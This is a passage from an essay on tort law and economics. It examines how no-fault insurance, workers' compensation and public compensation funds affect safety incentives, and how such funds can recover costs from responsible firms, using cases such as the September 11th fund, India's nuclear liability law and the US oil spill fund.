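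Nearly every state that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time. Insurance can make drivers less careful, so either change might explain a rise in deaths. Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects by comparing no-fault with compulsory insurance under ordinary liability. They used data for 1970 to 1998 from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and controlled for permanent differences between states and for national trends.

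They estimated that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Stricter limits on lawsuits were associated with more deaths, as one would expect if reduced liability was the cause. When they used only the years close to each law's adoption, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. That comparison is less exposed to slow changes within each state, but it uses much less data.

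Colorado's repeal of no-fault in 2003 offers a possible test in the other direction. Heaton and Helland (2019), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?*, studied how the change affected medical treatment and report that the characteristics of crash injuries barely changed over the period. This gives no sign that drivers became much more careful once they could be sued again, but it isn't evidence against that either, because the number of crashes can change while the typical injury stays the same.

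Under either system, insurers pay the damages, so most drivers feel the charge through their premiums. How insurers set those premiums may matter more than the liability rule. Winkler (2015), in *Effects of No-Fault Auto Insurance on Safety Incentives*, compared road deaths in 29 countries from 2005 to 2010 and found that limits on experience rating, the practice of adjusting each customer's premium to that customer's record, weakened the incentive to take care. No-fault by itself did not seem to weaken it. New Zealand and Australia's Northern Territory combined no-fault with flat-rate premiums, and Winkler found this combination harmful to road safety. However, countries differ in many other ways that affect road deaths, and Winkler's statistical model removes those differences less thoroughly than comparing the same state before and after it changed its law.

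Cummins and his co-authors also suggested keeping no-fault and making bad drivers pay much higher premiums. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that road deaths were higher where states raised the minimum coverage drivers had to buy. This is consistent with drivers taking less care when insurance covers more of the cost.

### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation also pays victims regardless of fault, but employers with more accidents usually pay higher premiums. Barth's *Workers' Compensation and the Prevention of Occupational Disease* describes how these premiums reward safe employers and punish those with poor records. A small firm pays close to the average rate for its type of business. A larger firm's premium depends more on its own record, and a very large employer's premium depends entirely on it.

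More generous workers' compensation makes injuries more expensive for employers and reduces the financial loss to injured employees. The model in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* predicts that higher benefits will raise injury rates less in firms whose premiums closely follow their own injury records, because those firms have more reason to prevent injuries.

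The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) estimated the net effect of workers' compensation on job deaths by relating benefits to death rates, using a 1982 household survey and new government data on work-related deaths. The employers' incentive appeared to outweigh any carelessness among workers. They estimated that job fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Every state had a workers' compensation law by 1982, so they extrapolated this figure from differences in benefits.

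They also found that employers recovered much of the cost through lower wages. This need not weaken deterrence, which comes from the part of the charge that a firm can change by being safer. If wages fall by the same amount at safe and dangerous firms, each firm still saves money by reducing its own premium.

The original switch to workers' compensation offers some evidence of what happens when both the award and the charge rise. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how 43 states replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Under negligence, the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, because many families received nothing. Under the new laws, most states paid benefits worth two to eight years' earnings. James Chelius studied machinery deaths in 26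 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that the laws reduced them. In a later analysis of the same data, the reduction became smaller and statistically insignificant under some specifications. Deaths in coal mining rose.

Employers still avoid much of the cost of injuries. According to a report by the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, hosted by the Teamsters (2021) union, employers cover only about 20% of the financial cost of workplace injuries and illnesses through workers' compensation. Workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest. Firms can also lower their premiums without becoming safer. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found evidence that many employers assign workers to job categories that sound safer than the tasks they perform. If Moore and Viscusi are right, even a charge well below the full harm can prevent deaths, although firms will not take precautions that only a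 larger charge would justify.

### Why the two schemes are hard to compare

Both schemes pay victims regardless of fault, yet the studies suggest they have opposite effects on deaths. The obvious difference is that no-fault reduced what careless drivers could expect to pay, whereas workers' compensation made employers pay for accidents that had often cost them nothing. This supports the theory's claim that an injurer's care depends on the charge, whatever the victim receives. It also suggests that weak deterrence should be fixed by correcting the charge without changing the award.

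But the schemes differ in much more than their charges. Employers keep accounts, buy safety equipment and can calculate whether a guard on a machine will pay for itself. Drivers make quick decisions, risk their own lives when they drive badly, and may not know their state's liability law. They can also be either victims or injurers, so a law that improves the award and reduces the charge changes their incentives in both roles.

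Employers also have a reason to improve safety that is unrelated to insurance, because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Econlib's *Job Safety* gives the example of an employer who will spend $10,000 to remove a risk if this allows wages to fall by $11,000. It notes that deaths on the job fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970 as incomes rose. Any study of how a compensation law affected accident rates over decades has to account for that trend. People living near a chemical plant have no wage to renegotiate, so evidence from employees may overstate how well a partial charge would protect these residents.

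Workers' compensation also separates the two payments less than it appears to. An employer that insures itself pays its injured workers directly, so the award and the charge are the same. For such firms, the scheme works like strict liability with a schedule of payments. Its good record is therefore evidence for making injurers pay whether or not they were careless, but only indirect evidence that a state can set the two payments independently.

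Experience rating also works only when accidents are frequent enough to show which firms are dangerous. A factory may have dozens of injuries a year, but a firm that could cause a catastrophe may never cause one. An insurer would have to judge that firm by its precautions, because a premium based only on past losses would not reflect the danger until after a catastrophe.

### When either side could have prevented the accident

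In Polinsky and Che's models, a court can cut the award and raise the charge with no loss of safety. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, argue that this can fail when either the injurer or the victim alone could have prevented the accident. In that case, the court must adequately compensate the victim as well as charge the injurer.

Their example is loosely based on an 1882 Iowa case in which a railway brakeman was killed while uncoupling cars that were moving too fast. The crew had not obeyed his signal to slow down. Suppose the railway could prevent such a death by spending 20, or the worker could by spending 40. If neither takes care, the worker dies, a loss of 100 to him, and the railway pays his family 100. The cheapest solution is for the railway alone to take care. The table gives the cost to each side.

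| | Worker takes care | Worker takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| Railway takes care | Railway 20, worker 40 | Railway 20, worker 0 |
| Railway takes no care | Railway 0, worker 40 | Railway 100, worker 100 |

If the worker expects the railway to be careful, he has no reason to spend 40, and the railway spends 20 to avoid paying 100. But if the railway expects the worker to protect himself, it can save its 20, and the worker, expecting a careless railway, spends 40 to stay alive. Each side's choice is sensible given the other's, so the situation can persist. Nobody dies and the railway never pays damages, but the precaution costs twice as much as it should.

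The two sides can also misjudge each other. In the game's remaining equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between taking care and not. With these figures, the railway takes care 60% of the time and the worker 80%, so there is an 8% chance that neither does. The expected total cost is 52, which is higher than in either stable outcome.

Now suppose the harm is property damage, which money can compensate for. If the victim receives more than 60 of the 100 lost, the remaining loss is less than the 40 that self-protection costs, so the victim takes no precautions. The injurer knows this and can avoid a charge of 100 only by spending 20 on precautions. In general, the victim's award must exceed the harm minus the victim's own cost of care.

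The award doesn't have to come from the injurer. D'Antoni and Tabbach say that any form of compensation will work, including public insurance, as long as victims know they will be paid. They therefore object only to the version of decoupling that cuts awards to save legal costs. Their argument supports a fund that pays victims in full, provided somebody still charges the injurer more than the precaution costs. Without the charge, the victim would stop taking care and the injurer would have no reason to start.

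D'Antoni and Tabbach model cases where money cannot compensate the victim, such as a death, in a large population of injurers and victims who adjust to what others do. A higher charge persuades more injurers to take care, so fewer victims protect themselves, which gives the remaining injurers a stronger reason to be careful. This makes the efficient outcome more likely but doesn't rule out the inefficient one. Liability insurance with a flat premium has the opposite effect, because potential victims know that the injurer has nothing to lose. They protect themselves, so no accidents occur and the insurance costs almost nothing, but the victims pay for all the precautions.

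D'Antoni and Tabbach think the theory may explain why drivers usually stop at pedestrian crossings in parts of the United States and Canada, while pedestrians in Italy and Israel must wait for a clear road, even though the liability rules are much the same. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and policing or custom could explain the difference equally well.

For catastrophes, the argument applies where potential victims can realistically protect themselves. Residents can move away from a refinery that might explode, and the firm might postpone repairs because it expects them to. A software supplier may count on its customers to keep backups. In such cases, a credible promise to compensate victims removes the injurer's reason to wait for them to act. This works for houses and lost business, but not for deaths.

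### Compensation and reputation

Gold (2016) argues in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence* that money paid to victims deters more wrongdoing than the same amount spent in other ways, at least in class actions for damages. This contradicts the premise behind Rosenberg's antitrust plan that only the total charge affects deterrence.

The argument is about reputation. The public thinks civil lawsuits should compensate people who were harmed. If class actions often give victims little, they begin to look like a way for lawyers to extort money from companies. A settlement then becomes weaker evidence that the company did anything wrong, so its customers and investors think less badly of it. A company that expects less damage to its reputation has less reason to avoid wrongdoing.

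This argument depends on several plausible claims, each of which could be weak in practice. The public would have to know how a settlement distributed the money, interpret a poor distribution as a sign of a bad case, and act on that judgement in a way that hurts the company. Public opinion may do little harm to a monopoly or a firm that sells mainly to governments.

Gold's argument applies differently to a compensation fund than to a class action that neglects its members. A fund that pays victims promptly does what Gold thinks the public values. A government that then sues the firm to recover public money may look more credible than a lawyer who keeps a share of the winnings. But if the fund pays and the firm settles its charge privately, there may be no public finding about what the firm did. Gold's reasoning would then favour publishing the evidence as well as compensating the victims.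 The accident itself will usually cause most of the damage to the firm's reputation, so reputational deterrence is least likely to depend on these measures when the cause is already obvious.

### Victims' own care and cooperation

Coal mining provides strong evidence that better compensation can make victims less careful. Studies of the leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 found that workers' compensation laws were associated with a 19% to 28% rise in fatal accident rates. Fishback and Kantor trace this rise to the way miners worked. Many were paid by the ton and could earn more by loading another car before setting new props under the roof. Under negligence law, a miner hurt by a roof fall was likely to get little or nothing because the employer could blame his carelessness, but workers' compensation paid him regardless of fault.

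The mine owners had a stronger reason to prevent accidents, and insurers offered lower premiums to safer mines. But a supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 men scattered through a mine, while a factory foreman could see 60 in about two hours. Checking every roof cost more than paying the extra claims, so owners paid the claims. The rise might partly reflect better reporting, though this is less likely for deaths than for minor injuries.

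The same shortcut can end in a sprained ankle or a death. When compensation led miners to risk their lives, they may have been thinking mainly of the more common injuries, which they would survive to collect the money. They took these risks even though the benefits replaced at most two-thirds of their lost income, so keeping the award slightly below the full loss may do little to keep potential victims careful.

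Unlike miners, bystanders to a catastrophe do not control the dangerous activity, so full compensation can't lead them to cause a reactor accident. But it can increase their losses by encouraging them to build in a danger zone, keep fewer backups or ignore a warning to leave. This effect is likely to be greatest when the danger is local, visible and long-lasting, and when people can protect property cheaply. A fund could refuse to cover buildings built after a warning, or reduce payments to companies that ignored basic precautions. Cutting everyone's award would also punish people who could not have taken precautions.

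A generous fund may also attract larger claims. A RAND study found that injury costs under no-fault car insurance, which was meant to save money by keeping disputes out of court, rose from 12% above those of ordinary liability insurance in 1987 to 73% above in 2004. Insurance Journal (2010) attributes the increase to a sharp rise in medical claims. *No-Fault Auto Insurance Reform in Michigan* (Born, Klein and Powell, 2024) reports that Michigan, which promised unlimited medical benefits and gave insurers little power to control them, had the highest car insurance premiums in the country by 2019. These costs came from the rules for paying claims, so a disaster fund could have the same problem even if it charged the responsible firm the right amount.

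Victims who have been paid may also give less help in proving the firm's fault. How much this matters depends on who holds the evidence. After an explosion at a plant, investigators need maintenance records, sensor data and testimony from employees. The neighbours know little about any of these, so the fund loses almost nothing if they don't help. Their help matters more in cases of long-term toxic exposure, where the victims may be the only people who know where they worked, what they touched and when they became ill.

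Under strict liability, much of the evidence a fund needs will be in the claim files it collects before paying. The fund can also require claimants to hand over records and give statements before they are paid, much as ordinary insurers do. Collecting evidence this way is harder if payments must go out within days, before anyone knows which questions to ask.

### Who owes the repair?

Even if a fund keeps people safe, it might leave out something that justice requires. Suppose a negligent firm destroys a family's house. A public fund pays for a new one within a month, and the government later collects the full cost from the firm. Philosophers of tort law disagree about whether justice requires anything more.

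The Canadian legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), argues that liability is a relationship between two particular people. The firm violated the family's right, so the firm owes the family repair. On this view of corrective justice, the charge and the award are the same obligation. Weinrib argues that deterrence and compensation, taken as separate goals, can't explain why this victim should collect from this injurer, since deterrence doesn't require that the victim receive the money and compensation doesn't require that the injurer pay it.

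The American legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky put more weight on the victim's power to act. Their theory of civil recourse, set out at length in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), holds that because the state forbids victims to take revenge, it owes them a lawful way to hold the wrongdoer to account. The victim may sue, settle or let the matter go. A fund that pays the family and takes away its claim removes this choice, even if the fund later recovers every dollar from the wrongdoer.

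The philosopher Jules Coleman once held a view much more compatible with decoupling. Under his early "annulment view", justice required the removal of wrongful gains and losses, but it didn't require the wrongdoer in particular to make good the loss. A careless driver usually gains little from a crash, so there may be almost nothing to take away. The victim's loss still has to be repaired, but in principle a public scheme could do that as well as a lawsuit. Even a fund that never charged the firm could therefore do justice to victims. The case for charging the firm would have to rest on deterrence or on fairness to taxpayers.

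Weinrib's best objection to the annulment view is that if it doesn't matter who repairs the loss, the firm that destroyed the house has no more reason to pay than a stranger does, which is hard to believe. Coleman came to accept much of this objection. In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), he held that wrongdoers have a duty to repair the wrongful losses for which they are responsible.

The annulment view's best reply comes from cases where the wrongdoer can't pay. If a firm wrongfully destroys a family's house and goes bankrupt, the family's right to repair from the firm won't get the house rebuilt. Weinrib can say that the community may help the family as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares benefits and burdens. But a family whose house burned down after a lightning strike would then seem to deserve the same help, and governments rarely offer to replace everything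 that natural disasters destroy. The annulment view can explain the difference, because only the first family suffered a wrongful loss. Someone who thinks both families should receive the same help will see the comparison as a reason to reject special funds for victims of corporate accidents.

A defender of funds can reply to Goldberg and Zipursky that victims of a mass accident have little individual power to begin with. Thousands of people share a few lawyers, most cases settle, and under Rosenberg's plan for compulsory class actions nobody could leave the class. Goldberg and Zipursky can respond that this is a fault in the procedure and no reason to abolish the right. Some victims want an answer from the firm more than they want its money. A fund could let each victim choose between a payment and a lawsuit, but a family without a home may not really be free to turn down immediate help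 for a trial that will take years.

These objections are strongest when the firm was at fault. If a careful firm has an accident and pays under strict liability, it is less clear that the firm wronged anyone, and so less clear that a fund separates a wrongdoer from a victim.

The legal form of the charge also matters to this dispute. A fund can pay the victim as an advance on what the firm owes, then pursue the victim's claim against the firm. This largely preserves Weinrib's link between wrongdoer and victim, though the victim no longer decides whether to sue. A fine of the same size, paid to the state for breaking a safety rule, would give the firm the same incentive but would not settle any of what it owed the victim.

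## How can a fund charge the responsible firm after paying victims?

A fund that has paid a victim can charge the responsible firm in four main ways. It can take over the victim's own claim, use a separate statutory right, demand repayment after an authority finds the firm at fault, or bill the firm for the fund's costs. The same accident can lead to a full charge under one method and no charge under another.

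Suppose an explosion at a fuel depot destroys a house worth $1 million, and a public fund pays the homeowner its full value within a month. Under the ordinary law governing the depot, the homeowner would have had to prove negligence to win damages.

### Subrogation

Subrogation gives the fund the victim's right to sue the firm. Private insurers use it routinely. After paying for a customer's wrecked car, for example, an insurer can sue the driver who caused the crash. The fund must prove everything the homeowner would have had to prove: that the firm was careless, that its carelessness caused the explosion, and that the house was worth $1 million.

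The fund's claim is also subject to every limit on the owner's claim. If a court would hold the owner 20% responsible for the loss because of petrol the owner stored in the garage, the fund can recover at most $800,000. If a statute limits the firm's liability to $250,000 per house, the fund can recover at most $250,000. The time limit for suing normally runs from the accident, so a fund that takes two years to process a claim may have only one year left to sue.

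An earlier settlement can do even more damage. Suppose the owner needed money at once and accepted $300,000 from the firm in return for giving up all claims. The fund can deduct that sum and pay only the remaining $700,000, but it usually has no claim left to take over. (Courts often make an exception if the firm knew when it settled that somebody else had already paid the victim.)

The fund normally controls the lawsuit, but if it has paid only part of the loss, the victim still has a stake in the result. Many American courts then apply a "made whole" rule, under which the victim collects the rest of the loss before the insurer receives anything, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. If the fund had paid $700,000 of a $1 million loss and the lawsuit brought in $500,000, the victim would take the first $300,000 and the fund would keep $200,000.

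For a fully paid victim, the amount that a subrogated fund can expect to recover is

q × min(A, L)

where A is the award, L is what the victim could legally have recovered after all defences and caps, and q is the chance of winning. With an award of $1 million, a cap of $250,000 and an even chance of success, the fund expects $125,000, a recovery rate of 12.5%. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, the firm took the precaution only if it expected a charge of more than 30% of the harm, even when liability depended on fault. A subrogated fund in this position would not change the firm's decision.

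### An independent right of recourse

A legislature can instead create a new debt that the firm owes directly to the fund. The statute may require the fund to prove only that the firm caused the explosion and that the fund paid for the damage. The petrol in the garage and the cap on the owner's claim then do not affect the fund's claim, unless the statute adopts the same limits. The fund can recover $1 million even from a firm that the owner could not have sued, and the time limit can start on the day the fund pays.

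The statute also has to prevent double payment. A firm that had settled with the owner for $300,000 and then reimbursed the fund for $1 million would pay $1.3 million for $1 million of harm. If the fund deducts the settlement from its award, it pays the owner $700,000 and recovers $700,000 from the firm. For the same reason, the statute must require either that the owner give up the right to sue or that courts take the fund's payment into account in any later lawsuit.

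### Clawbacks

A clawback usually requires the firm to repay the fund only if a regulator or court finds that the firm acted unreasonably, as in California's wildfire fund. If the depot was properly run, its owner owes nothing, so the clawback creates much the same incentive as a negligence rule. A careless firm can also escape the charge if nobody investigates or if the investigation ends in a settlement without a finding of fault.

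When an accident destroys the evidence, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. A missing maintenance log helps the firm if the fund must prove carelessness, but hurts it if the firm must prove that it was careful. Putting the burden on the firm therefore gives it a reason to keep good records and store copies elsewhere.

A clawback often has its own cap, usually on the total the fund can recover for one accident. If the explosion destroyed 1,000 houses and the fund paid $1 million for each, a $300 million cap would limit it to recovering $300,000 per house, even after it proved serious carelessness.

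### Levies

Under a levy, an agency bills the firm for the fund's costs. The bill can include administrative costs, so a $1 million award that cost $40,000 to assess could lead to a $1.04 million charge. The agency only has to show that the levy applies to the firm and that the costs are genuine. A firm that objects must usually start the legal challenge itself, and some statutes require it to pay the bill before doing so.

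If the agency bills a depot's owner for an explosion there, the owner has a reason to prevent the next one. If it divides the bill among every depot in the country, the levy works like a flat-rate premium and gives each firm little reason to be safer. Retrospective premiums, which firms owe after another firm in their industry has an accident, have the same problem.

### The same claim under each tool

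The first table gives the usual legal position, although a statute can change almost every entry.

| | Subrogation | Independent recourse | Clawback | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be proved | Everything the victim would have to prove | What the statute requires, perhaps only causation and payment | Usually that the firm was at fault | That the levy applies and the costs are genuine |
| Victim's defences and caps | Carry over | Don't carry over unless the statute adopts them | Don't carry over, but the clawback often has its own cap | Don't carry over |
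| Who controls the case | The fund, sometimes with a partly paid victim | The fund | The regulator or court that decides fault | The agency, unless the firm challenges the bill |
| Must the victim give up the right to sue? | Yes, to the extent that the fund has paid | Only if the statute requires it | Only if the statute requires it | Only if the statute requires it |
| If the victim has already settled | The claim has usually gone | The fund can still recover what it paid | The fund can still recover what it paid | The agency can still bill for what the fund paid |
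| Rank among creditors | Usually the same as the victim, with no security | No priority unless the statute grants it | No priority unless the statute grants it | Possibly higher, if the law treats the levy as a tax |
| Can the firm insure? | Yes, with ordinary liability insurance | Depends on the policy's wording | Depends on the policy and on whether the statute allows it | Usually not with ordinary liability insurance |

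The second table shows the charge for the $1 million house if independent recourse requires only proof of causation, the clawback has no cap, and the levy covers only the award. In every row except the second, the firm was careless and the fund can prove it.

| Facts | Subrogation | Independent recourse | Clawback | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
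| The firm took reasonable care | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| The owner was 20% responsible | $800,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A statute caps the owner's claim at $250,000 | $250,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| The owner settled for $300,000 and the fund paid $700,000 | Nothing | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| A statute bars the owner from suing | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

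The fund's rank among creditors matters when the firm can't pay everyone. Suppose the depot's owner has $1 million left and owes $1 million to the fund and $1 million to a neighbour whom the fund doesn't cover. If the two claims rank equally, the fund and the neighbour each get $500,000. If the fund ranks first, the neighbour gets nothing. The firm loses $1 million in both cases, so the ranking affects the neighbour but not the firm's incentive to be careful. Ranking the fund ahead of the firm's banks could improve safety, because a lender that might lose its money after an explosion has a reason to inspect the depot before lending.

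Insurance makes the fund more likely to collect, since an insurer may be able to pay when the firm cannot. But a flat-rate premium would weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, so a statute could let the firm insure most of the charge and require it to pay the rest itself.

### The vaccine programme's subrogation clause

The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays people injured by certain routine vaccines from a trust fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* explains that Congress also shielded manufacturers from lawsuits because it was concerned that litigation could lead to shortages. The programme covers sixteen types of vaccine, and the statute bars injured people from suing a manufacturer for more than $1,000 until they have gone through the programme and turned down its award (Congressional Research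 Service, 2026). The United States Code forbids the programme to pay anyone who has chosen to sue instead.

Under the subrogation clause, section 300aa-17 of title 42 of the United States Code (2010), the trust fund takes over all of the victim's rights relating to the injury, but it can't recover more than it paid. Suppose the fund pays $1 million to a child who suffers a serious side effect from a vaccine. If the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings, it is not liable to the child, so it owes the fund nothing either. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the statute also rules out claims that the manufacturer should have used a safer design.

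The fund could still have a claim if, for example, the manufacturer produced a defective batch, but it could recover only its $1 million. Shavell's theory would recommend charging a multiple of the harm to make up for cases the fund can't prove, but this limit prevents that.

In December 1987, before the programme had begun, Congress also repealed a procedure for finding cases worth pursuing. Under the original 1986 law, a court that had ordered compensation could send its record to the health secretary and the attorney general and recommend an investigation or a lawsuit. The government kept the right to sue, but there is no well-known case of the trust fund using the clause to recover money from a manufacturer.

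Congress never relied on subrogation to finance the programme. Manufacturers instead pay an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. The tax makes the industry pay for injuries, but a careful manufacturer and a careless one pay the same rate. Incentives for safety therefore have to come mainly from regulation, reputation and the few lawsuits that remain possible.

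### The September 11th fund's subrogation clause

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the 2001 attacks, in a law also meant to rescue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, could not consider negligence when deciding awards. Under the statute (49 U.S.C.A. § 40101), claimants gave up the right to sue anyone except participants in the terrorism when they applied, before they knew how much they would receive. There was a narrow exception for insurance and similar benefits. People who were already suing had to withdraw their suits, and those who had settled were generally ineligible.

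These rules preserved the claims that the government would take over, because nobody could settle with an airline and then collect from the fund. But section 408 of the statute limited each protected firm's liability to its insurance coverage, and section 409 applied the same limits to the government's right of subrogation. As the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002) explains, the government could recover only from parties whom the victim could have sued.

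The original law capped only the airlines' liability. In November 2001 Congress extended the caps to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center, but expressly excluded the private companies that screened passengers. A year later it capped the screening companies' liability too. Each change reduced what the government could recover for the awards it was paying.

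According to an official notice on GovInfo, the US government's document service, the fund paid $7.049 billion for 2,880 people who died and 2,680 who were injured, an average of about $1.27 million each. To recover a typical award, the government would have had to prove that an airline or another aviation firm had been negligent, most likely by letting the hijackers on board. It would also have had to collect from the firm's insurance before other claimants used it up.

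Those claimants wanted far more than the government had paid. Barry and Kwarta (2020), in *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*, put the total claims against the aviation firms at nearly $30 billion. (Both worked on the litigation, and Barry represented American Airlines.) By their account, 96 plaintiffs sought about $1 billion over deaths, while property owners, businesses and private insurers sought far larger sums. None of the claims they list belonged to the government.

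The courts allowed the aviation firms' insurers to pay claims in the order they were settled, without reserving a share for anyone else. In 2010 a group of property owners and private insurers settled claims of $4.4 billion for $1.2 billion, about 27% of what they sought, and the payments counted towards the firms' caps. If the government had recovered the same share of its $7.05 billion, it would have received about $1.9 billion, provided enough insurance remained. The last claim, for $13.7 billion, settled in 2017 for about $95 million, and no jury ever decided whether the airlines had been negligent.

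A successful government claim would have taken money from the same limited insurance available to bereaved families and uninsured businesses. It could not have raised the maximum charge on any protected firm. Congress could have given the government a right of recourse outside the caps, but a $7 billion claim against the airlines would have defeated the purpose of the rescue.

### India's recourse against nuclear suppliers

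An independent right of recourse avoids the weaknesses of the victim's claim, but a legislature can later take it away. India's 2010 nuclear liability act required a plant's operator to compensate victims regardless of fault, up to a cap, and the central government to pay the rest. Section 17 allowed the operator to recover from others. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025) lists three grounds: a contract provided for it, a supplier's defective equipment or materials led to the accident, or someone caused the accident deliberately.

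Suppose a private supplier sells the operator a faulty valve, the valve causes a release of radiation, and the operator pays a resident $1 million. Under the 2010 act, the operator could try to recover that sum from the supplier by proving that the valve was defective. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this right existed even if the contract did not mention it. The right was especially important because only government bodies could hold an operating licence, so without it the state could have to pay the full cost of an accident caused by a private supplier's mistake.

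Suppliers objected to the risk. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes their liability as open-ended and as a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the right of recourse had become a major obstacle for private companies. The suppliers had considerable bargaining power because they could refuse to sell, and India wants to increase its nuclear capacity from about 8.8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047.

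On 15 December 2025 the government introduced a bill to replace the 2010 act, partly to address industry concerns, according to Rediff's *Govt introduces bill to open civil nuclear sector to private players* (2025). The official gazette published the new law, the SHANTI Act, six days later. The act removes the defective-equipment ground, so the operator can now recover only if a contract allows it or if somebody intended to cause nuclear damage. The supplier of the faulty valve therefore owes nothing unless it agreed in advance to pay. The Wire, an Indian news site critical of the change, argued that the bill also closed off separate tort claims against operators that the 2010 act had allowed.

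The Act also changes the caps on operators' liability. The 2010 act set a single cap of 15 billion rupees for reactors with a thermal power of at least 10 megawatts. The new cap is 30 billion rupees for reactors above 3,600 megawatts, but it falls in steps to 1 billion for those of 150 megawatts or less. The maximum charge for the operator of a 100-megawatt reactor is therefore one-fifteenth of what it was. Private companies can now operate reactors, so the lower caps can benefit them as well as the state. The government still pays any compensation above the cap.

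Accounts differ on whether the Act is fully in force. Norton Rose Fulbright says it took effect on 21 December 2025, while a Chambers legal guide says its provisions start on dates chosen by the government. In August 2026 the Department of Atomic Energy opened a consultation on draft rules, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India on SHANTI Act* (2026) reported that the American nuclear industry was preparing a detailed response.

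There is a reasonable case for the change. It brings India closer to international nuclear conventions, which generally make the operator alone responsible to victims. CSIS's *Back in Play* argues that American companies can now compete to sell reactors and fuel in India. An operator that wants protection against bad equipment can still negotiate for it, and a supplier confident in its product should be willing to offer it for less.

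But an operator has a reason to buy this protection only for compensation it would have to pay itself. If an accident does 100 billion rupees of harm and the operator's liability is capped at 15 billion, the government pays the other 85 billion. The operator gains nothing by paying a supplier more to cover that part. To charge the supplier for it, the government would need its own right of recourse.

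## Do funds recover their money when the firm can pay?

Oil companies, the larger French industrial employers and the operator of the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands could mostly afford to repay the funds that compensated their victims. Oil companies have paid most of the cost of large American spills, often by doing the cleanup themselves. The Groningen operator has paid most of its bills while contesting nearly all of them. French employers have repaid only a small part of what France's asbestos fund has spent.

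### The US oil spill fund

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the owner or operator of a ship, pipeline or drilling site strictly liable for removing spilled oil and for the damage the oil does, with narrow exceptions such as acts of war. A fisherman who loses a season's income must first send a claim to this "responsible party". If the company denies the claim or doesn't settle it within 90 days, the fisherman can sue or apply to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the Coast Guard runs.

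The fund then takes over the claim and bills the company. It can add interest, administrative costs and lawyers' fees, so a solvent company that is plainly liable gains little by letting the fund pay its victims. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that recovered money goes back into the fund, and that up to $150 million a year is available for cleanup, claims and damage to natural resources without a new vote of Congress.

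Much of the fund's income has come from a tax on all oil. The tax was 9 cents a barrel and raised about $500 million a year, according to the opinion article *Trump and Congress Just Gifted Big Oil a Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer* (2025). Careful and careless companies paid the same rate, so any incentive to take care has to come from the bills that follow a spill. Congress let the tax expire on 31 December 2025, as it had done before. FLOW Water Advocates, a Michigan environmental group, warns in *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* that states and taxpayers may have to pay for spills without the tax.

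The Act also limits what a responsible party owes. The operator of an offshore well must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but in 2010 it owed at most $75 million (since raised to about $168 million) for other damage, such as lost income. Ships have limits based on their type and size, which cover both cleanup and damage. Liability is strict up to the limit, but a company loses the limit's protection if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules, or if it fails to report the spill or help with the cleanup.

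A company that spends more than its liability limit can ask the fund for the difference. In 2004 the tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled 264,000 gallons of crude oil. Its owner, Frescati Shipping, arranged the cleanup, but the law limited its liability to $45 million, so the fund reimbursed it for $88 million. The government and Frescati then sued the oil company that had chartered the tanker, because the charter contract promised a safe berth. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *CITGO Asphalt Refining Co. v. Frescati Shipping Co.* in March 2020, more than 15 years after the spill.

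In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that 51 large spills from vessels since 1990 had cost between $860 million and $1.1 billion. The responsible parties had paid 72% to 78% of this and the fund had paid the rest. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, the precaution pays for itself if the firm expects to pay at least 60% of the harm, so a firm that expected to pay three-quarters would take it.

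The audit counted what companies spent directly as well as what they repaid. The fund's recovery rate on its own payments would be a poor measure of what polluters pay, because companies that accept responsibility usually pay for the cleanup before the fund has to. The fund is left with a disproportionate share of the cases where money is hard to recover, such as when the oil has no known source, the shipowner is bankrupt or the costs exceed the liability limits.

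### Why BP paid so far beyond its limit

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's liability limit for damages other than cleanup costs was $75 million. By 2018 the company estimated that the accident had cost it about $65 billion.

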